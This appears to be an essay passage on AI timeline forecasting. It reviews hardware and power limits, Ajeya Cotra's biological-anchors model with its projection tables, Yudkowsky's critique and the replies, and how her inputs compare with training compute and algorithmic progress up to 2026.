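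The cost of factories is another possible limit. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's 2004 remark that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. A leading factory cost roughly $3 billion at the time, so at that rate one would cost nearly $500 billion today. The actual cost is around $20 billion to $30 billion. The projected cost was about 20 times too high, and a forecaster who relied on it would have predicted too early an end to progress.

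Electricity limits the largest single machines much sooner than it limits price-performance. The power needed by leading AI supercomputers has been doubling every year, and the chips in a data centre as powerful as Colossus 2 draw close to a gigawatt. After nine more years at that rate, one machine would need about 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States.

Kurzweil replies to such arguments that a new technology has always replaced one that stalled. The history of clock speed partly supports him, because graphics chips kept improving by doing more calculations at once. A projection of operations per dollar made in 2001 would have been much more accurate than a projection of clock speed.

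However, graphics chips were already on sale when clock speeds stalled. A replacement for the silicon transistor would first have to move from the laboratory into production, then compete with an industry that has spent 60 years refining its product. Past replacements are a good reason not to treat the 200-fold ceiling as final, but forecasters can't use them to predict when the next one will arrive.

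### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined a hardware projection with an estimate of the brain's computing power in much more detail than Moravec or Kurzweil had. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI". She told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she meant software that would have as much impact as the Industrial Revolution and make the economy grow about ten times faster. According to Epoch AI's guide, the report treats computing power as a key bottleneck for AI progress.

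Cotra began by estimating how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. She used six "biological anchors", which together gave a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). One of the lowest anchors was the computation a person's brain does while growing up, which comes to 10^24 operations at Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second for about 10^9 seconds (32 years). The highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10^41 operations.

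Most of the weight went to three anchors based on neural networks. In simplified form, they use

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second. Cotra set it at 10^16, about ten times the brain estimate, because she expected AI to be somewhat less efficient. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. H, the "horizon", is how many seconds of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback on one example.

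Nobody knew what H, the time before feedback arrives, should be, so the three anchors covered a range from seconds to years. If F = 10^16 and N = 10^13, training takes 10^29 operations when feedback arrives after one second, and 10^35 when it arrives after 12 days, or about a million seconds.

Cotra then projected what people could afford:

- Hardware performed about 10^17 operations per dollar in 2020. This would double every two and a half years and level off later in the century.
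- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP.
- Better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years, up to a limit.

The table works through these assumptions, with a halving time of three years for algorithms and economic growth of 3% per year.

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
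| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $5.7 billion | $510 billion |
| Operations in that run | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 3× | 10× | 1,000× |
| Equivalent with 2020 algorithms | 10^27 | 9 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^35 |

The illustrative run with one-second feedback becomes affordable in about 2030, and the one with 12-day feedback in about 2049. Both use the same brain estimate, so the gap of almost 20 years comes from a guess about how machines learn.

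Cotra's average over all the anchors gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Scott Alexander reports these estimates in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of her report and the dispute that followed.

### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a series of imaginary dialogues, the first set in 1988, when Moravec forecasts strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and computers use computing power so differently that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much a machine would need. The number of operations a machine needs depends on the method, and nobody knew which method would work. A better method could cut the requirement by many orders of magnitude.

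Yudkowsky also thought the anchors left forecasters too much freedom. Moravec had used the computing power of one brain, while Cotra's approach required about ten trillion times as much computation. Yet Moravec's date was about 20 years away when he published it, and Cotra's was about 30. Yudkowsky suspected that forecasts put AI around 30 years away whatever their inputs.

Cotra's defenders replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken an upper bound for a prediction. In their view, the report estimates when it would become affordable to build transformative AI with the machine learning of 2020, without assuming that it will be built that way. Since somebody may find a better approach first, the result is a rough upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky had included a version of this argument in the dialogue and granted that it had some merit, but he still concluded that the estimate gave very little information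 about when AI would arrive.

The defence is reasonable for the method but less so for the published dates, because a 50% chance by 2052 is a prediction rather than a limit. According to Alexander, Cotra first treated the cost of a single training run as an upper bound, later gave reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by using it as her central estimate.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a narrower criticism, which later events bore out. Cotra said she had spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on projecting hardware, algorithms and spending. The commenter doubted that the report should make anyone much less uncertain about AI timelines.

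### How the inputs have held up

Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040, in August 2022. She had become more optimistic that training with quick feedback would be enough, and she expected AI to speed up AI research before it could do everything else.

Her projections of hardware and spending were fairly accurate for the first five years. They imply that the largest training run of 2025 would take 4 × 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released that year, is about 5 × 10^26. An H100 rented for $2 an hour, running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, performed about 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar, less than twice what she projected.

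Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months, whereas she had assumed a halving every two to three years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews her inputs and reports an analysis by Crox. Using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, Crox found that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute, which combines spending, hardware prices, the length of training runs and algorithms.

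The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the first year in which developers could afford the equivalent of 2 × 10^35 operations with 2020 algorithms. Under the original assumptions, that year is 2050.

| Change to Cotra's assumptions | Year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2050 |
| Training requirement ten times higher | 2055 |
| Training requirement ten times lower | 2046 |
| Hardware doubles every 1.4 years | 2042 |
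| Algorithms halve the requirement every eight months | 2034 |

Even the fast end of Epoch AI's range for hardware has only half the effect of the faster algorithms. But the last row assumes 14 years of steady progress at a rate estimated from about a decade of language models, and it omits Cotra's limit on algorithmic gains. It is as vulnerable to a break in the trend as the clock-speed roadmap was.

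Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If better algorithms have halved the computation needed nine times since 2020, that would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^28 operations with 2020 algorithms. This is toward the low end of Cotra's range, yet such models can already do much skilled intellectual work. Much of their training consists of predicting text, with feedback after every token, so the anchors that required weeks or years of experience per example now look far too pessimistic for this kind of work. Her forecast is still unresolved, because the world economy is not growing ten times faster.

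Faster progress also makes the brain estimate less important. Training compute has grown about fivefold per year, and the compute needed for a given result has halved every eight months, which is a further factor of 2.8 per year. Together, these make effective compute grow about 14-fold per year. At that pace, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by less than a year, compared with four or five years around 2050 in Cotra's model. The error would matter more once spending on training grows more slowly.
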